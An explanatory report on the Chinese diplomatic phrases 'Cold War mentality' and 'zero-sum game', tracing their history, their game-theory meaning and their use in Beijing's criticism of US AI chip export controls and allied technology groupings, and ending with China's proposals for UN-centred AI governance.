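# "Cold War mentality" and "zero-sum game" in Chinese criticism of US AI policy

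## What do "Cold War mentality" and "zero-sum game" mean, and where do the phrases come from?

"Cold War mentality" (冷战思维) and "zero-sum game" (零和博弈) are stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy. Chinese officials use them, often together, to criticise other governments, above all the United States. As they use the phrase, a government with a Cold War mentality still thinks in terms of rival blocs, containment and ideological enemies, as Washington and Moscow did between the late 1940s and 1991. A government that sees a zero-sum game believes it can win only what others lose. Both phrases long predate the dispute over artificial intelligence, but Chinese officials now also apply them to American AI policy, including the export controls on advanced chips.

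### One answer, taken apart

On 20 July 2020 a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin about an article on the Pentagon's website. In it Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, had named China and Russia as America's top strategic competitors, with China the bigger problem. According to the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2020* (2020), Wang replied that certain Americans had always viewed China with a "Cold-War mentality and zero-sum game mindset". He closed by urging Washington to reject both, along with its "ideological bias".

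The Chinese for the first phrase combines 冷战, cold war, and 思维, thinking. "Mentality" and "mindset" are both fair translations, and the ministry's translators used both in Wang's answer, with "Cold-War mentality" near the start and "Cold-War mindset" by the end. The phrase often follows the verb 摒弃, to discard. Huacheng's *Buzzword|Cold War mentality 冷战思维* (2020), a vocabulary lesson on a Guangzhou news site based on Wang's remark, prints the verb beside the English. The verb matters a little because it implies that the accused can change by giving up a way of thinking, which a word like "enemy" would not imply.

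Wang also said this thinking consisted of containing China, "ideological confrontation", and forming a "clique" of states. In July 2024 China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, added countries' pursuit of "absolute security" at the expense of others.

### Zero-sum in mathematics and in diplomacy

The phrase "zero-sum game" comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Strictly, a game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to zero in every possible outcome, but a game with any other fixed total can be treated the same way. For example, if two players always divide ten points, subtracting five from each score makes the total zero without changing either player's incentives.

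Matching pennies is the textbook example of a zero-sum game. Two players, A and B, each show one side of a coin. A wins a dollar from B if the sides match and loses a dollar to B if they differ.

| Zero-sum game | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | A +1, B −1 (total 0) | A −1, B +1 (total 0) |
| A shows tails | A −1, B +1 (total 0) | A +1, B −1 (total 0) |

The players have nothing to negotiate about, since whatever helps A hurts B by the same amount. Now take two countries that each choose between low and high tariffs, with made-up numbers for how well each country does:

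| Positive-sum game | B keeps tariffs low | B raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps tariffs low | A 3, B 3 (total 6) | A 0, B 4 (total 4) |
| A raises tariffs | A 4, B 0 (total 4) | A 1, B 1 (total 2) |

Here the combined score depends on what the countries choose. Both do better if both keep tariffs low than if both raise them, and people call this possibility of joint gain "positive-sum". The two countries may still not achieve it. Each scores one point more by raising its tariffs, whatever the other does, so if each looks only to its own score, both end up with one point. They fail to cooperate even though neither has a zero-sum mindset.

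The diplomatic phrase and the mathematical one therefore mean different things. Wang was describing an attitude when he said that some Americans think only one side can win. He didn't say what each side stood to gain or lose, and without that nobody can tell whether the attitude is mistaken. In the strict sense, hardly anything between two nuclear powers is zero-sum. The Cold War was not, since both sides would have lost a nuclear war. The tariff table also shows why it is risky to infer the attitude from behaviour. A country may restrict trade because it wants its rival to lose, or because it fears being the only one that stays open.

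Chinese officials offer "win-win cooperation" (合作共赢) as the opposite of Cold War mentality and the zero-sum game. Its fullest early statement is probably the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Build a New Type of International Relations Featuring Win-Win Cooperation* (2016), which first ran on the front page of *Study Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. The ministry argued that Western theories of international relations treat the zero-sum game as "an unalterable tenet", and that countries should instead expand their common interests and look for outcomes that benefit them all. This corresponds to the top left-hand corner of the tariff table. The article says less about how to keep countries there when each could gain by leaving. It proposes dialogue, partnerships without alliances, and an "enlightened view" of national interests, which is mostly an appeal for restraint.

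### From NATO's expansion to Xi's Moscow speech

Chinese leaders were using "Cold War mentality" by 1997, when they applied it to military alliances. On 23 April that year, Presidents Jiang Zemin of China and Boris Yeltsin of Russia signed a declaration in Moscow in favour of a multipolar world, one with several centres of power. In a single sentence of the *Russian-Chinese Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World* (1997), they said that "the cold-war mentality must be abandoned" and opposed "bloc politics". They did not mention zero-sum games. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1997) reported the same day that the two governments were objecting to NATO's expansion without naming NATO, while Russian officials denied that the statement was aimed at any particular nation.

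That September Jiang told the Communist Party's congress that "the Cold War mentality still exists", and went on to criticise growing military blocs. The Chinese political scientist Wang Jisi (2008) quotes the passage in *Multipolarity Versus Hegemonism*, an essay written in about 1998, as the most authoritative statement of the official view. These are early uses, but not necessarily the first. China and Russia still invoked the spirit of the 1997 text in May 2026, in a new declaration on multipolarity that Xinhua published as *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*.

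The two phrases were already being used together by the time Xi Jinping made his first foreign trip as president. In a speech to students in Moscow on 23 March 2013, *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development*, Xi (2013) said that nobody could live in the 21st century with "a zero-sum mentality of the Cold War". This official English version combines the two phrases, while China Daily's report of the speech, *Opportunities, not threats* (2013), lists old mentalities from the Cold War era and zero-sum games separately. Xi presented win-win cooperation as the only practical way to peace and development, and he accused no country by name. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2016 article, he repeated the point at a central party conference on foreign affairs in November 2014, so Chinese diplomats who used the two phrases after that were repeating Xi's own language.

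### Other people's Cold War

An American reader may find it somewhat hypocritical for Chinese officials to treat Cold War thinking as a fault of other powers, since China took part in the Cold War itself. It fought the United States in Korea, allied itself with Moscow, broke with Moscow in the 1960s and received Richard Nixon in 1972.

The historian Covell Meyskens argues in *There Never Was a Cold War China* that the term 冷战 ("Cold War") hardly appeared in newspapers or on the radio under Mao. In the 1950s, he writes, the press usually put it in quotation marks, and Chinese media dropped the marks only in Deng Xiaoping's time. China was nonetheless deeply involved in the conflict. Meyskens notes that between 1964 and 1980 Beijing put around 40 per cent of its national construction budget into the Third Front, a vast programme of inland industry meant to survive an American or Soviet attack.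 But the party described its efforts as building socialism and fighting imperialism, not as part of a Cold War.

*Elementos discursivos de la Guerra Fría en la interpretación china* (Yongsheng Xu, 2023), a study of Cold War language in Chinese politics, media and scholarship, cites one of the cases where the term appeared in quotation marks. In November 1952 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, ran an article demanding a stop to the "Cold War", which its author described as an American policy for the profit of arms contractors. The term may have been rare, but it was already used, as it is now, for something Washington did. Xu also counted more than 7,000 items attacking American imperialism in *People's Daily* between 1950 and 1955, which suggests that "imperialism" was the more common term of criticism.

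After the break with Moscow, China could place itself outside both camps. Deng told the UN General Assembly in 1974 that the two superpowers were "vainly seeking world hegemony", as Wang Jisi recounts, and put China in the Third World. Later officials speak from this position, which has a basis in fact but omits China's alliance with Moscow in the 1950s, which was bloc politics by any definition. It also omits the period when China was helping to contain the Soviet Union. When Beijing and Washington jointly declared against "hegemony" in 1972, Wang Jisi observes, they clearly meant the Soviet Union's.

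### How often, and in answer to what

"Cold War mentality" had become a standard Chinese reply to American strategy papers long before the subject was AI. In 2009 the Obama administration's National Intelligence Strategy listed China among the countries that challenged US interests, and Beijing at once told Washington to abandon its "Cold War mentality and prejudices", according to Asia Times. In January 2018 the Pentagon made long-term competition with China and Russia its chief priority. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington answered that people with "a Cold War and zero-sum game mindset" were bound to see only conflict, according to the Shanghai news site SHINE (*Chinese embassy spokesperson denounces US Cold War mentality*). In October 2022 the Biden administration's national security strategy described China as the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly,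 the power to reshape the international order. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning opposed "the outdated Cold War mentality and zero-sum mindset", according to the Russian state outlet RT (*US should abandon 'outdated Cold War mentality'*).

In each case the Americans had just written that they regarded China as a rival, so the charge had some basis. But a rivalry need not be zero-sum, and none of these replies explained why seeing China as a rival meant seeing the contest as zero-sum.

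Responsible Statecraft's *Chinese perceptions of 'Cold War' behavior by the US predate current rise*, from 2020, tracks how often "Cold War mentality" appeared, in Chinese and in English, in the archives of *People's Daily* and *Global Times*, a more commercial and more nationalist party newspaper. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. In Chinese, mentions rose gradually in *People's Daily* and more sharply in *Global Times* in 2015, as relations with the Obama administration worsened. In English, they were fairly flat, with a slight recent rise in *Global Times*. The magazine took the difference as a sign that the phrase supports a nationalist story aimed at readers in China.

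That may well be right, but a keyword count alone can't prove it. Mentions also go up when a newspaper prints more articles. A search does not separate an editorial from a quotation, or a complaint about Washington from one about Tokyo, and the magazine notes that Japan, South Korea and India were also frequent targets of Cold War language. The same study found an early spike of the plain term "cold war" in *People's Daily* at the start of the US-Soviet arms race, which seems to conflict with Meyskens's finding that the term was nearly absent. Both can be true if the spike was high only relative to the term's usual low frequency.

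Foreign Ministry press conferences would be a better place to count the phrases, because the speaker is always official. Research on them has mostly measured tone. In *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*, Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021) collected nearly 23,000 pairs of questions and answers from 2002 to 2020 and used software to score the positive and negative words in every answer about the United States. The scores were most positive in 2011, then fell under Xi, faster after 2018, and were lowest at the end of the period. Mochtak and Turcsanyi did not count either phrase.

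Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, dated the foreign ministry's turn to a more combative style, nicknamed "wolf warrior" after a series of Chinese action films, to July 2019, with a slight softening after September 2022. They thought tighter party control of the ministry was a likelier cause than nationalism or geopolitical tension, though they do not claim to have proved it. Qi Yu, a senior party personnel official, had become the ministry's party secretary in January 2019. If they are right, harsher language from Beijing partly reflects changes within the Chinese government. The pairing of "Cold War mentality" and "zero-sum game", however, does not follow their timeline. The embassy used it a year and a half before the turn, and Mao Ning used it just after the softening began. It seems to be a permanent part of Beijing's vocabulary that does not depend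 on changes in tone.

### Who is speaking

The speaker's rank is therefore often more informative than the phrase itself. Wang Jisi divided Chinese views of the world into a "standard" line, which national leaders, newspaper editorials and government spokesmen present, and the more varied opinions of specialists. The specialists argue over how to interpret the standard line but rarely depart from it.

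When Xi uses a phrase, it becomes guidance for everyone below him. The foreign minister applies it to particular countries and disputes, and ministry and embassy spokespeople repeat it, daily when needed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Rules for Thee, but Not for Me* describes this division of labour for a different stock message, that China is a responsible upholder of the international order. The foreign ministry delivers that message mainly through its chief, Wang Yi, though Xi and a vice-premier have also given important speeches on the theme. State media, especially *Global Times*, have more freedom in what they say, and scholars have the most, though theirs is still limited.

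A spokesman's use of the formula is therefore weak evidence of anything new. On 6 August 2020, about two weeks after his first answer about Esper, Wang Wenbin took another question about him. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 6, 2020* (2020), he referred reporters to an interview Wang Yi had given the day before, then urged Washington to discard its "outdated Cold War mentality, arrogance and prejudice". This time he left out zero-sum thinking. Later that month, another spokesman, Zhao Lijian, used both phrases to criticize the US secretary of state, according to Xinhua's *Pompeo's remarks on CPC full of Cold-War mentality, zero-sum game mindset* (2020). Wang's omission is not good evidence of a change of policy.

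Leaders also tend to be vaguer than spokespeople about whom they are accusing. Jiang in 1997 and Xi in 2013 condemned a mentality without saying whose it was, whereas the spokespeople named the United States. These few texts don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a direct accusation from Xi would deserve more attention than the same words from a ministry spokesperson. Mochtak and Turcsanyi point out that the ministry edits its transcripts before publication, sometimes leaving out questions and adjusting answers. They treat the published English as a highly authoritative record of what the Chinese state wants foreigners to hear, but a much poorer guide to what its leaders believe.

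## Which US AI policies does China criticise in these terms, and how does Washington answer?

Chinese officials object mainly to US chip controls, the broader "small yard, high fence" strategy, and US-led groups that exclude China. In the thirteen official statements below, they use "zero-sum mentality" only twice and never use "Cold War mentality".

| Date | Speaker | About | Either phrase? | Other terms |
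|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2022 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | Controls on AI chips | Neither | "technological hegemony" |
| 7 Mar 2024 | Wang Yi, foreign minister | "Small yard, high fence" | Neither | "mistakes with historic consequences" |
| 14 Jan 2025 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Worldwide chip licensing | Neither | "hierarchy", "new technology Cold War" |
| 7 Mar 2025 | Wang Yi | Technology barriers | Neither | "iron curtain" |
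| 16 May 2025 | Lin Jian, Foreign Ministry | Guidance on Huawei's AI chips | Neither | overstretching national security |
| 18 Jul 2025 | Commerce Ministry | Sales of an Nvidia chip to China | "zero-sum mentality" | "suppression and containment" |
| 27 Jul 2026 | Commerce Ministry | Threat of sanctions on AI firms | Neither | "AI hegemony" |
| 19 Aug 2026 | Lin Jian | Draft letter to US partners | "zero-sum mentality" | taking sides, rival camps |
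| 9 Sep 2026 | Mao Ning | Accusations of copying US models | Neither | smears |
| 14 Sep 2026 | Guo Jiakun | Essay by the head of Anthropic | Neither | "fearmongering" |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Xie Feng, ambassador in Washington | US approach to AI | Neither | "iron curtain" |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Guo Jiakun | Rule on remote use of chips | Neither | "economic coercion" |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Commerce Ministry | Rule on remote use of chips | Neither | abuse of export controls |

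These are prominent examples, not a full count. Some come from news reports that quote only part of what the speaker said and may have left out a relevant phrase.

China's more common complaint is that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. This is a more modest charge than zero-sum thinking, because it implies that some controls are legitimate but that the United States applies them too broadly. China licenses exports too, so it could hardly object to all controls. The charge of zero-sum thinking is much harder to settle because it concerns motive.

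### Chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the main controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers needed an American licence to supply China with the most advanced computing chips, goods for supercomputers, or equipment for factories that make advanced chips (for processors, roughly the 14-nanometre generation or newer). The bureau would normally refuse licences for factories owned by Chinese companies. The rules also covered some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States.

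The bureau's reasons were mostly military. It said China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous systems, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, added that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". Her remark is the closest of these to what Chinese officials call ideological bias.

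Mao Ning answered the next day that Washington "politicizes and weaponizes" technology and trade and had abused export controls to protect its "technological hegemony", as Jeong reported in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. Five days later she used the phrases "Cold War mentality" and "zero-sum game", but about President Biden's national security strategy.

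In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy almost nothing, and the rest faced caps. According to trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted security conditions.

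Guo Jiakun said on 14 January that Washington was "imposing hierarchy in the AI field" according to how close countries were to it, and that its real aim was to deny developing countries technological progress. According to Mo (2025), in *China voices opposition to US new export rules*, he also said the US export rule had raised concerns about a "new technology Cold War". Guo attributed those concerns to "various sectors", and they were about where the policy might lead, not whether Washington had a Cold War mentality. The rule did rank countries, but that doesn't show its purpose was to hold the lower tiers back, since the caps could also serve to stop chips reaching China through those countries.

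The rule hardly took effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) that an older requirement remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about compliance, as Chinese companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance restating the requirement.

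Also in May 2025, the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, could break American export rules because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or produce them. It also warned of the consequences of letting US chips train Chinese AI models. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) reports that on 16 May Lin Jian accused Washington of overstretching national security and of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against conduct abroad. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a fair enough description, because the guidance could apply to a Chinese company using a Chinese chip in China. Washington replies that a chip made with controlled technology remains subject to the controls.

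The first "zero-sum" remark in the table came in response to a US decision to allow chip sales. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under earlier limits. According to press reports, US officials reasoned that Huawei could already make equivalent chips and that they did not want China to develop a domestic substitute. *Cooperation should replace zero-sum mentality* (Wang, 2025) reported that on 18 July a Commerce Ministry spokesperson urged Washington to abandon its "zero-sum mentality" and remove more restrictions. The sale was positive-sum, since Nvidia got revenue and Chinese companies got chips. But the reported motive was to keep Chinese customers dependent, which made the ministry's criticism easier to support than in 2022, when the US reasons concerned weapons and surveillance.

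Washington loosened the controls again in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal for exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 with case-by-case review, on conditions that included testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The next big restriction targeted remote access. Chinese companies had been training AI models on American chips in foreign data centres, without importing them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China must obtain a US licence within 90 days, and the department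 will review applications case by case. EconoTimes's *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for some of this access as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip speed. That is around 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies. Washington said it wanted to stop companies from getting round the existing controls.

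The next day, Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) and complained that it interfered with China's trade with other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times's *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both accused the United States of departing from understandings between the two sides. Xi and Trump were due to meet within days, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese officials may therefore have found it more useful to hold Washington to its commitments than to criticise its mentality, but this is a guess, and Mao Ning had left out both phrases in 2022, when no summit was so close.

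### Small yard, high fence

In this metaphor, the yard is the set of technologies the United States protects, and the fence is how strictly it protects them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, adopted it publicly on 12 October 2022, five days after the first chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the idea had circulated in think tanks for years and that "we are now implementing it". He said the yard had to contain the "chokepoints" of foundational technologies, so that rivals could not use American and allied technology against the countries that developed it.

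In the same speech, Sullivan also answered the Cold War charge, saying that his government would "not carve the world into rigid blocs" and was avoiding the temptation to see everything through strategic competition. He replied to Beijing more directly in April 2023, arguing in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* that the controls were "tailored measures" and not a "technology blockade" (Sullivan, 2023). He said they covered a narrow slice of technology and a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily". He added that trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of making China lose wherever possible.

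His account has two weak points. He said in 2023 that the measures were not aimed at emerging economies, but less than two years later the same administration considerably widened them by capping chip sales to most of those economies. He had also spoken in 2022 of preserving American and allied technological leadership "for generations to come". That goal concerns relative gains, meaning how well a state does compared with its rival, and goes further than keeping particular chips out of particular weapons.

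Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the fullest Chinese case against the policy on 7 March 2024. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Wang Yi on Global AI Governance*, 2024), he said that a "small yard, high fence" in AI would lead to "mistakes with historic consequences".

Wang argued that such barriers cannot block other countries' technological development. He repeated the point a year later, listing Chinese achievements made under pressure, from the atomic bomb to the AI company DeepSeek. "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," he said, according to Newsgd's *Wang Yi on scientific and technological innovation* (2025). This is somewhat at odds with Guo's complaint, two months earlier, that American rules were meant to deprive China of progress. A policy can have a hostile aim and fail, but the more completely it fails, the less damage there is to complain of. Sullivan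 had promised something narrower than stopping Chinese progress. If China builds advanced chips with its own technology, the United States has lost some of its lead but has still kept American technology out of Chinese weapons.

Wang also said that the barriers fragment international supply chains. Sullivan would reply that the controls affect only a small part of trade. That answer was stronger in 2023 than after the Diffusion Rule, which required data-centre builders in most countries to plan around American licences.

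The third claim was that barriers weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks. This claim is the most specific to AI, because a dangerous system could cause harm far from the country that built it. In April 2023, Sullivan listed climate, economic stability, health and food security as subjects for cooperation with China, but not AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, so the chip controls had not made such talks impossible, though they may have made them harder.

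### Choosing partners

Chinese officials use the term "small circles" (小圈子) for US-led or allied groups that set rules or share technology without China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes seems to fit that description. It brought together government bodies that test advanced AI models, and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. Its stated purpose was technical, to help members develop common testing methods and share their findings.

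Pax Silica is more openly strategic. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain to build a secure supply chain for the materials and chips behind AI, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The EU joined in June 2026, citing supply-chain security and new opportunities for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August the declaration had 24 signatories, while a looser American statement on AI partnership, also from June, had 35.

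On 15 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling those 35 countries that they could not combine a commitment to Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives" that made conflicting demands on them. The draft did not name China, but Xi had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization the month before, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the Reuters report as carried by AsiaOne, quotes an unnamed US official who said "you can't have it both ways" and found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

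There is a reasonable security argument for this. Pax Silica is meant to reduce its members' dependence on rivals for critical minerals as well as chips, and China had already used its near-monopoly of some minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. A member with commitments to Beijing might undermine that effort. Reuters wrote more bluntly, in its own words rather than the official's, that the United States hoped to "starve China of resources" in the AI race.

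On 19 August, a reporter asked Lin Jian about the letter, and his answer is the clearest recent example of "zero-sum" in a Chinese statement about AI. He said that China opposed "taking sides and camp-based confrontation" and hoped all parties would "abandon the zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队* (Dong and Sun, 2026) reports that he used 零和思维, "zero-sum thinking", and not the set phrase 零和博弈, "zero-sum game". He did not say 冷战思维, "Cold War mentality", although rival camps are a large part of its meaning.

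The Chinese embassy in Washington was milder, telling Reuters that it opposed politicising trade and technology and that doing so would hold back AI development worldwide and serve nobody's interests, according to Wang and Shen (2026) in *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗*. Global Times was harsher than either, calling the demand a "typical zero-sum geopolitical maneuver", though Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, attribute that description to Chinese observers, not the government.

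Lin's charge fits this case better than most. Under the draft letter, a country that joined the Chinese organisation would lose its place in the American one, so each new member for one side would be a loss to the other. Washington would be choosing to create that conflict, since AI cooperation does not require it. But the letter was an undated draft, and Reuters could not determine when the State Department meant to send it or whether the wording might change first. In November, Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in the Astana Times, still described Kazakhstan as a partner of both.

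### The exchanges of September 2026

The dispute then moved from hardware to AI models, as American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July, when reports said that Washington was considering sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry called this "AI hegemony" and a double standard. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that leading Chinese models had come out at about the same time as American ones. The timing is weak evidence against distillation, because a company can distil an existing model while preparing its own, and similar release dates don't show where the training data came from.

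In early September the FBI and two other US security agencies issued an advisory about "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models. The ministry dismissed it as groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Mao Ning was more conciliatory on 9 September. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, asked Washington not to smear China, and said that two major AI powers should cooperate more, as Wan and Feng (2026) reported in *外交部：中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作*.

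Three days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales to China, but also that any slowdown would need Chinese cooperation. Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from a Global Times editorial the day before, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). The phrase is poor evidence of what either government thought, because it comes from a newspaper editorial about a businessman's essay.

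In the same report, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". That sounds more zero-sum than any of Amodei's remarks quoted there. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, also quoted in the report, raised a more practical problem with Amodei's position. She asked what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI while denying it the most advanced chips.

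In a Newsweek interview on 30 September, after Xi's visit to the United States, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, warned the US not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, an image that Wang Yi had used about technology in March 2025. Xie also made the zero-sum criticism without using the term, saying that the two countries should race to catch up with each other and not "wrestle", with one winning and the other losing. According to ChinaTechNews's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), Xie said that the two governments had held their "first AI Dialogue" during the visit and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They planned another round of talks for November, the month Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips.

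## What does China propose instead?

China proposes a system of global AI rules centred on the United Nations, in which all countries have an equal right to develop the technology and developing countries have more say. Beijing first set this out in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It has since added a UN resolution, two action plans and a new international organisation in Shanghai. In September 2026 it opened a direct dialogue on AI with Washington.

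### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A few days later, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The Initiative consists of eleven short, non-binding recommendations.

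In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" from developing AI. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The phrases "Cold War mentality" and "zero-sum" do not appear in the official English version, but the complaint behind them does. Wang Wenbin also listed ideology, blocs and containment when he explained Cold War thinking in 2020. The Initiative is about conduct, which is easier to check than a mentality. Anyone can see whether a government restricts exports or forms a group without China, though deciding whether the group exists "to obstruct" others still means judging its members' motives.

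The other main recommendations are broad:

| Subject | What China proposed | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size, strength or social system | Whether countries must sell each other the technology |
| Testing | Testing and assessment based on levels of risk | Who would test, and which results would stop a release |
| Control | Developers should keep AI under human control | How anyone would verify this |
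| Military use | A "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries | Which weapons or decisions are off limits |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers should obey local laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's social order | What counts as interference |
| Decisions | Consensus, with a larger voice for developing countries | What happens when countries disagree |
| Institutions | Support for discussing an international AI body within the UN framework | What powers the body would have |

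The recommendation on access matters most to the dispute with Washington. If equal rights mean only that no country may forbid another to build AI, the American chip controls hardly violate them, since China is still free to build AI with its own chips. If they include the right to buy what a country needs abroad, the controls clearly violate them, but China's restrictions on mineral exports might too.

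Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, saw both real safety content and self-protection in the Initiative. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he wrote that the Initiative's language on testing, risk levels and human control resembled American, British and European proposals, but that Beijing was also protecting its access to AI and its national sovereignty. The UN suited both aims because developing countries have far more weight there than in the G7 or the OECD, the main clubs of rich democracies.

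Huang showed that China had complained about access before the Initiative. In a 2022 paper on AI ethics, China denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". In July 2023, its UN ambassador told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony.

There are also reasons to doubt how far such texts guide China's behaviour. Huang noted that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned China's own practices. ChinaTalk's editors added that the Initiative's support for open-source AI was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

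A government with selfish reasons for a proposal can still be sincere about the risks, particularly when an accident would hurt it too. China's behaviour two weeks later is modest evidence that it was sincere. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu repeated the Initiative's position on equal rights. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, backed a plan to test new models before release. Still, China had been willing to discuss safety at a Western summit despite its preference for the UN.

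### From principles to promises

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity, meaning the skills, data and computing power they need to use and develop the technology. The United States supported it, just as China had supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. American support suggests that Washington did not see AI purely as a zero-sum game with China, but the evidence is weak because the resolution is non-binding and leaves out military AI.

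That September Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York. It covered digital infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and again backed the UN as the main channel for AI governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same day. The Trump administration had published its own AI plan, *Winning the Race*, three days earlier.

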